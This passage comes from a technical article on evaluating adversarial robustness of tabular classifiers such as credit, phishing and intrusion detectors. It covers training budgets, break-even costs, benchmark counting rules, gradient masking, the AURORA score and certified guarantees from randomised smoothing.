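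*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a later version, reports that disclosure worsened the standard rule's performance by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and the robust rule's by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 percentage points). The direction of the result is fairly secure, but its size is uncertain. The comparison after disclosure covers 252 weeks of individual behaviour under the standard rule and 216 under the robust one.

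The rules also had little accuracy to lose in two of the three tasks. On new data, three phone behaviours explained about 2% of the variation in income and less than 1% in intelligence, but 62% in phone activity. A bank with a much more accurate model might lose more accuracy by making it robust.

### How people differ from a simulated attack

A simulated attack searches for the most damaging change, but the Kenyan participants were much less precise. When the app asked them to act like high earners without showing the formula, they made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what the formula rewarded. When they could see the formula, they made about 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts. All of these estimates are too noisy to rule out no change.

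The aims also differ, because CAA is designed to make the prediction wrong, whereas the participants wanted a higher payment, even if the rule already overestimated their income. If everyone raises their score by the same amount, lowering the rule's constant removes the resulting error completely. Björkegren and colleagues point out that manipulation harms prediction when some people find it easier than others, because a high score may then reflect skill at gaming the rule. They estimate that the most adept tenth of participants could change their behaviour at least 2.5 times as easily as the least adept tenth.

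Manipulation can even improve predictions. If the applicants a lender wants to approve find it easier than others to change a behaviour, the change is evidence in their favour. An adversarially trained network cannot learn this from worst-case changes, because they do not reflect which applicants would actually make them.

TabularBench therefore better shows what a determined attacker with access to the model could do, while the Kenyan experiment is closer to what a lender should expect from ordinary applicants. A lender that plans only for the determined attacker may train with a larger budget than it needs and lose accuracy as a result.

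### A procedure for choosing the budget

TabularBench compares each network with and without adversarial training, so it does not show how the loss in clean accuracy changes with the training budget. A team can measure this on its own data.

1. Choose several training budgets, from zero to slightly more than the expected attacker could afford.
2. Train several models at each budget with different random seeds, to see how much accuracy varies by chance.
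3. Set each model's cut-off so that all of them wrongly flag the same share of unaltered ordinary rows, such as 5%.
4. Attack each model afresh with the budget expected of a real attacker, and measure recall before and under attack.
5. Plot clean recall against recall under attack, and drop any model that another beats on both.
6. Choose among the rest according to how often attacks are likely and what each kind of error costs.
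7. Test the chosen model on later data.

The third step prevents a model from looking robust only because it flags more rows. It would have revealed this problem immediately in the hardened TabNet on the phishing data. If staff can review only a fixed number of cases, the team could instead set every model to flag the same share of all rows.

The plot should also include a model trained without the features an attacker can change. Kireev and colleagues found with card payments that too large a training budget can do more harm than removing those features. The budgets should be closer together where clean recall starts to fall quickly, since the theoretical loss in clean accuracy grows faster than the budget. Testing on later data matters because validation data can understate the loss, as they did in Feedzai's study.

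Estimating the attacker's budget is the hardest part, but rough estimates can help. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to each reward. The predicted costs correlated with the measured ones at 0.75 but were generally too low.

A survey with hypothetical questions produced less accurate cost estimates, about 100 times too high for sending texts. Even so, Björkegren and colleagues predicted an error of $3.64 after disclosure for the income rule based on these estimates, compared with $3.59 for a rule based on the measured costs and $3.88 for the standard rule. For intelligence, the survey-based rule brought no improvement. These results are the model's predictions, as no participants faced the survey-based rules.

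### How often attacks must happen

The phishing results can illustrate the sixth step if we suppose that the networks were trained with different budgets. The table shows accuracy on all links when attackers alter none, a fifth or all of the phishing links, assuming that half of all links are phishing and nobody alters legitimate ones.

| Network | None altered | A fifth altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|
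| TabNet, standard | 94.6% | 86.3% | 53.2% |
| RLN, standard | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.7% |
| RLN, adversarial | 93.3% | 89.4% | 73.8% |
| VIME, adversarial | 92.5% | 90.1% | 80.7% |
| STG, adversarial | 86.2% | 85.8% | 84.1% |
| TabNet, adversarial | 70.0% | 69.2% | 66.2% |

TabNet with ordinary training is the most accurate model when attackers alter fewer than about 6% of the phishing links. The hardened RLN is best between about 6% and 10%, the hardened VIME from 10% to 65%, and the hardened STG above 65%. The hardened TabNet is never the most accurate, even though it has the highest recall under attack.

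A break-even calculation for RLN shows where such figures come from. The two versions make these errors for every 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate links.

| Error | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate links flagged | 55 | 86 |
| Phishing links missed, if none are altered | 54 | 47 |
| Phishing links missed, if all are altered | 892 | 438 |

Hardening RLN adds 31 false alarms. It also catches seven more phishing links if attackers alter none of them, and 454 more if they alter all of them. If attackers alter a share q of phishing links, hardening catches 7 + 447q more, which equals 31 when q is about 0.054. If a false alarm and a missed phishing link are equally bad, hardening is worthwhile when attackers alter more than about 5% of phishing links.

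The equal split between phishing and legitimate links is unrealistic for most filters, and missing a phishing link may cost more than a false alarm. Let s be the share of all links that are phishing, and let m be the cost of a missed phishing link divided by the cost of a false alarm. Hardening is then worthwhile if

s × m × (0.007 + 0.447q) > (1 − s) × 0.031.

| Phishing share of all links | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Break-even share of phishing links altered |
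|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5% |
| 10% | 1 | 61% |
| 10% | 10 | 5% |
| 1% | 1 | Never worthwhile |
| 1% | 10 | 67% |
| 1% | 100 | 5% |

A loss of 1.2 points of accuracy on a balanced benchmark can therefore be well worth accepting or far too large, depending on where a company uses the model. When phishing is rare, almost all the loss comes from extra false alarms.

The calculation assumes that real attackers are as effective as CAA with an L2 budget of 0.5. If their changes succeeded half as often, the break-even share would be roughly twice as high. The calculation also uses the published cut-offs. A stricter cut-off for the hardened RLN would reduce false alarms, but it would also reduce the gain under attack.

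The share of attacks may also change suddenly. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent several months using 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rules, then took $30,000 in a single day. Based on data from before that day, robustness would not have seemed worth the lost accuracy. A lender could guard against this by calculating the loss from one such day as well as the average loss.

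Björkegren and colleagues suggest in their 2020 paper that an organisation could vary robustness with the amount of manipulation it sees, for example by using a weighted average of the standard and robust rules. A team using neural networks could similarly keep several models trained with different budgets and switch to a more robust one when attacks increase.

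## Checking a hardened model

Robust accuracy depends on the test as well as the model, so a weak test can make a fragile model look safe. Before accepting a hardened model, a reviewer can check how the test counts rows, whether the altered rows could exist, and whether the attack works.

### Counting the rows

In TabularBench, Simonetto and colleagues attack only rows from the critical class that the model already classifies correctly. Rows the model misclassifies before the attack still count as errors in the total. An attack succeeds if the altered row satisfies the domain constraints, stays within the budget and is misclassified. If the attack returns a row that violates the constraints, the benchmark restores the original and counts it as correct.

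Suppose a test has 1,000 phishing links and the model flags 900 of them. An attack gets 500 of those 900 past the model with valid changes, and another 150 only with impossible rows, meaning feature values that no real link could have. It fails on the remaining 250. The model therefore still catches 400 links under attack if only valid changes count, but 250 if impossible rows count too.

| Counting rule | Calculation | Robust accuracy |
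|---|---|---|
| Impossible rows count as correct | (250 + 150) / 1,000 | 40% |
| Same rule, without the 100 links missed from the start | 400 / 900 | 44% |
| Links with impossible rows left out | 250 / 850 | 29% |
| Impossible rows count as successful attacks | 250 / 1,000 | 25% |

The benchmark's rule is reasonable because nobody can submit an impossible row. But the 150 links are untested and may not be safe. If a better attack found valid changes for 100 of them, robust accuracy would fall from 40% to 30%. An attack that returned only impossible rows would leave robust accuracy at 90%, the same as with no attack. A report should therefore give four counts: links the model misclassified before the attack, links where a valid row fooled it, links where only an impossible row fooled it, and links where no row fooled it.

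### Tests that ignore domain constraints

When Simonetto and colleagues ran their attack on the credit data without the constraints, the recall of all five ordinarily trained networks did not change. RLN's recall, for example, stayed at 68.3%, but fell to 0.0% under the constrained attack. The unconstrained attack produced impossible rows, which the benchmark counted as correctly classified, so the attack appeared weaker even though an attacker with fewer rules should do more damage.

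On the phishing data, ignoring the constraints can even reverse the apparent effect of adversarial training. The table gives recall under attack, in percent.

| Network | Standard training, unconstrained attack | Standard training, constrained attack | Adversarial training, unconstrained attack | Adversarial training, constrained attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 90.1 | 10.8 | 56.6 | 56.2 |
| TabTransformer | 82.5 | 8.9 | 57.8 | 56.7 |
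| STG | 59.6 | 58.0 | 90.3 | 90.0 |
| VIME | 53.3 | 49.5 | 72.7 | 69.8 |
| TabNet | 29.9 | 11.0 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

Adversarial training reduced RLN's recall from 90.1% to 56.6% under the unconstrained attack, which suggests the model became much less robust, but raised it from 10.8% to 56.2% under the constrained attack. Perhaps the unconstrained attack stops once it finds an impossible row that fools the network, which happens quickly with an undefended network but takes longer with a hardened one.

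The unconstrained and constrained attacks give nearly the same results for the hardened phishing networks, but a team can't assume this will hold elsewhere. On the credit data, the hardened VIME kept a recall of 65.5% under the unconstrained attack but only 10.4% under the constrained one.

### Gradient masking

An attack can also fail because the model has no useful gradient for it to follow. This is called *gradient masking*, and it hides a weakness without removing it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes three ways a defence can cause it. The gradient may be missing or wrong, for instance because the defence rounds its inputs; it may change at random from one prediction to the next; or it may be too small or too large to use.

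A gradient attack can fail even when the model is no more robust, as the earlier logistic example shows. The applicant's logit was 0.4, and an L∞ change of 0.167 could bring it to the threshold. If we multiply every weight and the constant by 1,000, the logit becomes 400. In the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use, the probability of default then rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient of the loss to 0, so a gradient attack starting from this row has no direction to follow. But the model still classifies every row as before, and a change of 0.167 still brings this applicant to the threshold.

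*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) notes that models with masked gradients often remain vulnerable to attacks that don't use gradients. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) lists three checks: a direct attack should work at least as well as examples made for another model, an attack with many small steps should work better than one with a single large step, and accuracy should approach zero as the allowed change to the input grows. Published results on tabular data contain several warning signs.

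| Warning sign | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Search beats the gradient attack | TabNet, botnet data: recall of 96.1% under the gradient attack, 0.0% under search | Simonetto and colleagues |
| Examples made for another model beat a direct attack | Random forest, credit data: recall of 6.5% with VIME's examples, 27.5% under direct attack | Djilani and colleagues |
| A larger budget makes the attack less successful | STG, credit data: recall of 38.5% at ε = 1, 48.9% at ε = 5 | Simonetto and colleagues |

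None of these models had a defence, so the signs can have other causes. A random forest has no usable gradient, and the botnet data's 360 constraints probably blocked the gradient attack. A reviewer can test whether the constraints are responsible by running the gradient attack without them and counting every changed prediction, even on rows that break the constraints. If predictions change often, the gradient is usable and the constraints are blocking the search.

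Like the BIM result described earlier, the STG result must come from a failure of the attack, possibly because of its step size. The network's true recall at ε = 5 is at most 38.5%. Including the examples found at smaller budgets in the results for larger ones would prevent this kind of error.

Masking can also be partial. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes ways to measure how much masking is present that take little compute and don't require a new attack for each defence.

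### Longer searches and larger budgets

Simonetto and colleagues tested undefended networks with different lengths of both parts of CAA, their combined gradient and search attack. Raising the gradient steps from 10 to 100 lowered recall by less than four points in every case. Lengthening the search sometimes had a much larger effect, as it did for RLN on the botnet data.

| Search iterations | Recall under attack |
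|---|---|
| 50 | 95.8% |
| 100 (standard) | 94.0% |
| 200 | 24.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.0% |

Doubling the search from 50 to 100 iterations lowered recall by less than two points, so a tester could easily have stopped there. Raising the budget would not have exposed the problem either, because recall was 94.0% at ε = 0.5, 1 and 5. STG's recall on the same data stayed at 95.3% in all these tests. STG may be robust because 324 of the features are immutable, or a different attack might lower its recall.

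For hardened networks, TabularBench compares adversarial training alone with the most robust combination of adversarial training and added rows. On the phishing data, the combination remained more robust for RLN, VIME and TabTransformer when the searches were longer. The difference was largest for TabNet at ε = 5, where recall stayed above 40% with added rows and fell to 0% without them.

At the standard budget of 0.5, TabNet without added rows had a recall under attack of 91.8%, slightly higher than the 89.9% of the best combination, which used CTGAN rows. But it also flagged 59% of legitimate links, compared with about 20% for the CTGAN version. The false alarms and the results at the larger budget both favour the CTGAN version.

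The hardened TabNet's 40% recall at ε = 5 still needs an explanation. If each of the 63 features runs from 0 to 1, two links can be at most √63, or about 7.9, apart. A budget of 5 therefore lets an attacker change most of a link's features, and attacks with that budget reduced every undefended network's recall to 2.3% or less. The hardened TabNet may rely on features that the attacker can't change, or the search may have failed to find adversarial examples that exist. Running a longer search at ε = 5 and testing the model on adversarial examples made for other networks would help settle the question.

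### AURORA and its combined score

AURORA, an open-source tool from Silva and colleagues, runs several attacks and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100. It includes five attacks:

- A2PM, which adjusts numbers within set limits and swaps categories
- Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, which search for the model's decision boundary by querying it
- ZOO, which estimates slopes
- the Carlini and Wagner attack, which needs the model's gradient.

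Each attack can be set to produce any wrong class or one chosen class. Attacks designed for images also have constrained versions, which round whole-number features and leave one active category per categorical feature, but only after the attack has finished.

AURORA gives less weight to implausible changes. It measures the distance D between the original and altered rows, counting each category swap as 2, and compares it with a threshold:

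T = 2 × number of categorical features + sum of the absolute medians of the numerical features.

Changes up to T keep their full weight. The weight then falls in a straight line to 0.1 at a distance of 2T, and continues to shrink beyond that. Beyond the threshold, invalid category codes add to the distance. The final score is

100 − (targeted success rate + share of predictions changed + relative loss of accuracy) / 3,

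with the first two terms discounted for implausible changes.

Silva and colleagues tested the CatBoost intrusion detector described earlier but left out the Carlini and Wagner attack because CatBoost has no gradient. The average score uses all the attacks, while the worst-case score uses the most damaging result for each of the three terms.

| Attacks used | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
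| A2PM and the constrained versions | 65, "robust" | 13, "not robust" |
| The original unconstrained versions | 83, "very robust" | 73, "robust" |

Unconstrained HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of predictions, but its altered rows were at a distance of about 147, compared with a threshold of 4. AURORA's discount therefore reduced the 81.8% to 0.12%, as intended. Silva and colleagues warn that users can misjudge a model by testing it with unsuitable attacks, as the scores of 83 and 73 show.

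The formula makes this mistake likely. If every altered row is wildly implausible, the first two terms are close to zero, and the third can lower the score by at most 33 points. The model would score about 67 and be labeled "robust" even if the attack had destroyed its accuracy. The tool would be safer if it reported that the test was invalid.

### What a single score hides

The average of 65 includes ZOO, which changed no predictions. Without ZOO, the published figures average about 54, or "moderately robust". Adding more attacks that fail would raise the score further, even though an attacker needs only one that works. A2PM made 84.5% of the hostile connections it targeted look harmless, and processed the whole sample in less than a fifth of a second.

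Even the worst-case score may overstate robustness, because it uses only the strongest single attack for each term, and different attacks may succeed on different rows. A stricter test would count a row as robust only if every attack failed on it.

The plausibility threshold is also debatable. Changing two categorical features gives a distance of 4, just below the threshold of 4.03, so the attacker can change both a connection's protocol and its state without penalty. For a table of standardised numbers, whose medians are often close to zero, the threshold could be so low that AURORA discounts ordinary changes. The validity checks don't cover relationships between features, which Silva and colleagues suggest adding in future work.

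Combined scores can hide differences between classes as well. Constrained Boundary Attack changed 9.4% of the detector's predictions overall.

| Class predicted before the attack | Connections | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 263 | 5% |
| Hostile type 1 | 260 | 6% |
| Hostile type 2 | 428 | 12% |
| Hostile type 3 | 49 | 31% |

The rarest type was the most vulnerable. Predictions changed for 15 of its 49 connections, and 10 of those became "harmless". With so few connections, the true rate of changed predictions could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 45%, so a team concerned about this type would need to test more of them.

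Overall robust accuracy can also hide weak subgroups within a class. If a model withstands attack on 90% of 900 applicants with long credit histories and on 20% of 100 with short ones, its overall robust accuracy is 83%, but a fraudster would imitate the applicants with short histories.

TabAttackBench (He et al.) reports an attack's success rate separately from the size and plausibility of its changes. This is less convenient than a combined score, but it lets a reader see whether a low success rate comes from a strong model or from an attack that made only small changes.

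### Guarantees for mixed features

A successful attack proves that a model is fragile, but a failed attack may have missed a change that would reverse the prediction. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy. A lower limit comes from counting only the correct predictions that have a *certificate*, a proof that no allowed change can reverse them. Exact solvers can provide certificates for tree ensembles, but sometimes take days.

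*Randomised smoothing* works with any type of model. It makes many copies of a row, adds random noise to each, and returns the prediction that most copies receive. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, give the standard guarantee. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a share p of the copies receive the winning prediction, no L2 change smaller than

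R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can reverse the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5, a 90% vote guarantees the prediction up to a distance of 0.64, and a 99% vote up to 1.16.

The formula assumes the worst-case model that could have produced the vote. For a 90% vote, that model has a flat decision boundary with 10% of the noisy copies on the far side. The boundary is 1.28σ from the row, so the row must move that far before the vote is tied.

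A tester has to estimate p, typically from 100,000 noisy copies of each row. Even if all the copies get the same prediction, the distance that can be guaranteed with 99.9% confidence is at most about 3.8σ. Horváth and colleagues avoid sampling by using ensembles of single-split stumps. Each stump uses one feature and the noise in each feature is independent, so they can calculate the distribution of the total score almost directly.

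The method finds the most damaging swap for each categorical feature, without adding noise to the categories. It then adds up the effects of the worst few swaps and shifts the distribution of scores by that total. This gave the first joint certificates for numerical and categorical features. The table shows the percentage of rows with a correct, guaranteed prediction, averaged over the two classes.

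| Categories an attacker can change | Credit, L2 budget 0 | Credit, 0.5 | Credit, 1 | Census, L2 budget 0 | Census, 0.5 | Census, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.1 | 67.3 | 57.1 | 77.5 | 68.1 | 48.7 |
| 1 | 52.7 | 41.7 | 37.1 | 66.0 | 53.9 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 29.3 | 23.8 | 16.8 | 51.4 | 37.5 | 21.5 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 36.7 | 24.1 | 10.3 |

A model that always gave the same answer would score 50% everywhere in this table. The guarantees on the credit data are therefore of little use once an applicant can change one category and adjust a few numbers.

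*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends joint certificates to any type of model. It proves that separate certificates for numbers and categories can't simply be combined. Suppose a score of 1 leads to approval, and an attacker can lower it by 0.6 with numerical changes or by 0.6 with a category swap. The approval survives either attack alone, but not both together, which lower the score to −0.2.

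One method adds normally distributed noise to the numerical features and randomly replaces categories. For each allowed set of category changes, it finds the least favourable model consistent with the observed vote and calculates how that model would vote on the altered row. It then keeps the lowest result across all the sets. In a small test on the Adult census data, more than 30% of rows still had a guarantee at an L2 distance of 1.9 when the categories were fixed. When two categories could change, no row had a guarantee beyond 0.75.

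Delattre and colleagues describe this test as a sanity check. The model was a linear classifier, and a short formula can give its worst case without smoothing, so the method's value for tabular neural networks is still unclear.

Domain constraints can be safely omitted from a certificate, though not from an attack, because a guarantee for every change within the budget also covers the changes that satisfy those constraints. The resulting certificate may be too pessimistic, however. A smoothing certificate applies only to the smoothed model, so a bank that deploys the original network loses the guarantee.

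### An acceptance checklist

A reviewer can ask the team to show that it has done the following.

1. **Definition:** state the norm, scale, budget and domain constraints, and explain why they fit the expected attacker.
2. **Ordinary performance:** report recall, false alarms and MCC on unaltered rows, and compare models at the same false-alarm rate.
3. **Counts:** list how many rows the model missed from the start, how many valid attacks succeeded, how many attempts produced only impossible rows and how many found nothing.
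4. **Attacks:** attack the final model with gradients, with search and with examples made for other models, and count a row as robust only if it survives them all.
5. **Stress tests:** lengthen the search at least tenfold and raise the budget, and investigate any result that improves or stays flat.
6. **Classes and subgroups:** give clean and robust results for each, with the number of rows.
7. **Guarantees:** where a certificate is practical, provide one for the model that will be deployed.
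8. **Changes:** repeat the tests after retraining, moving the cut-off or replacing a pretrained model's context.
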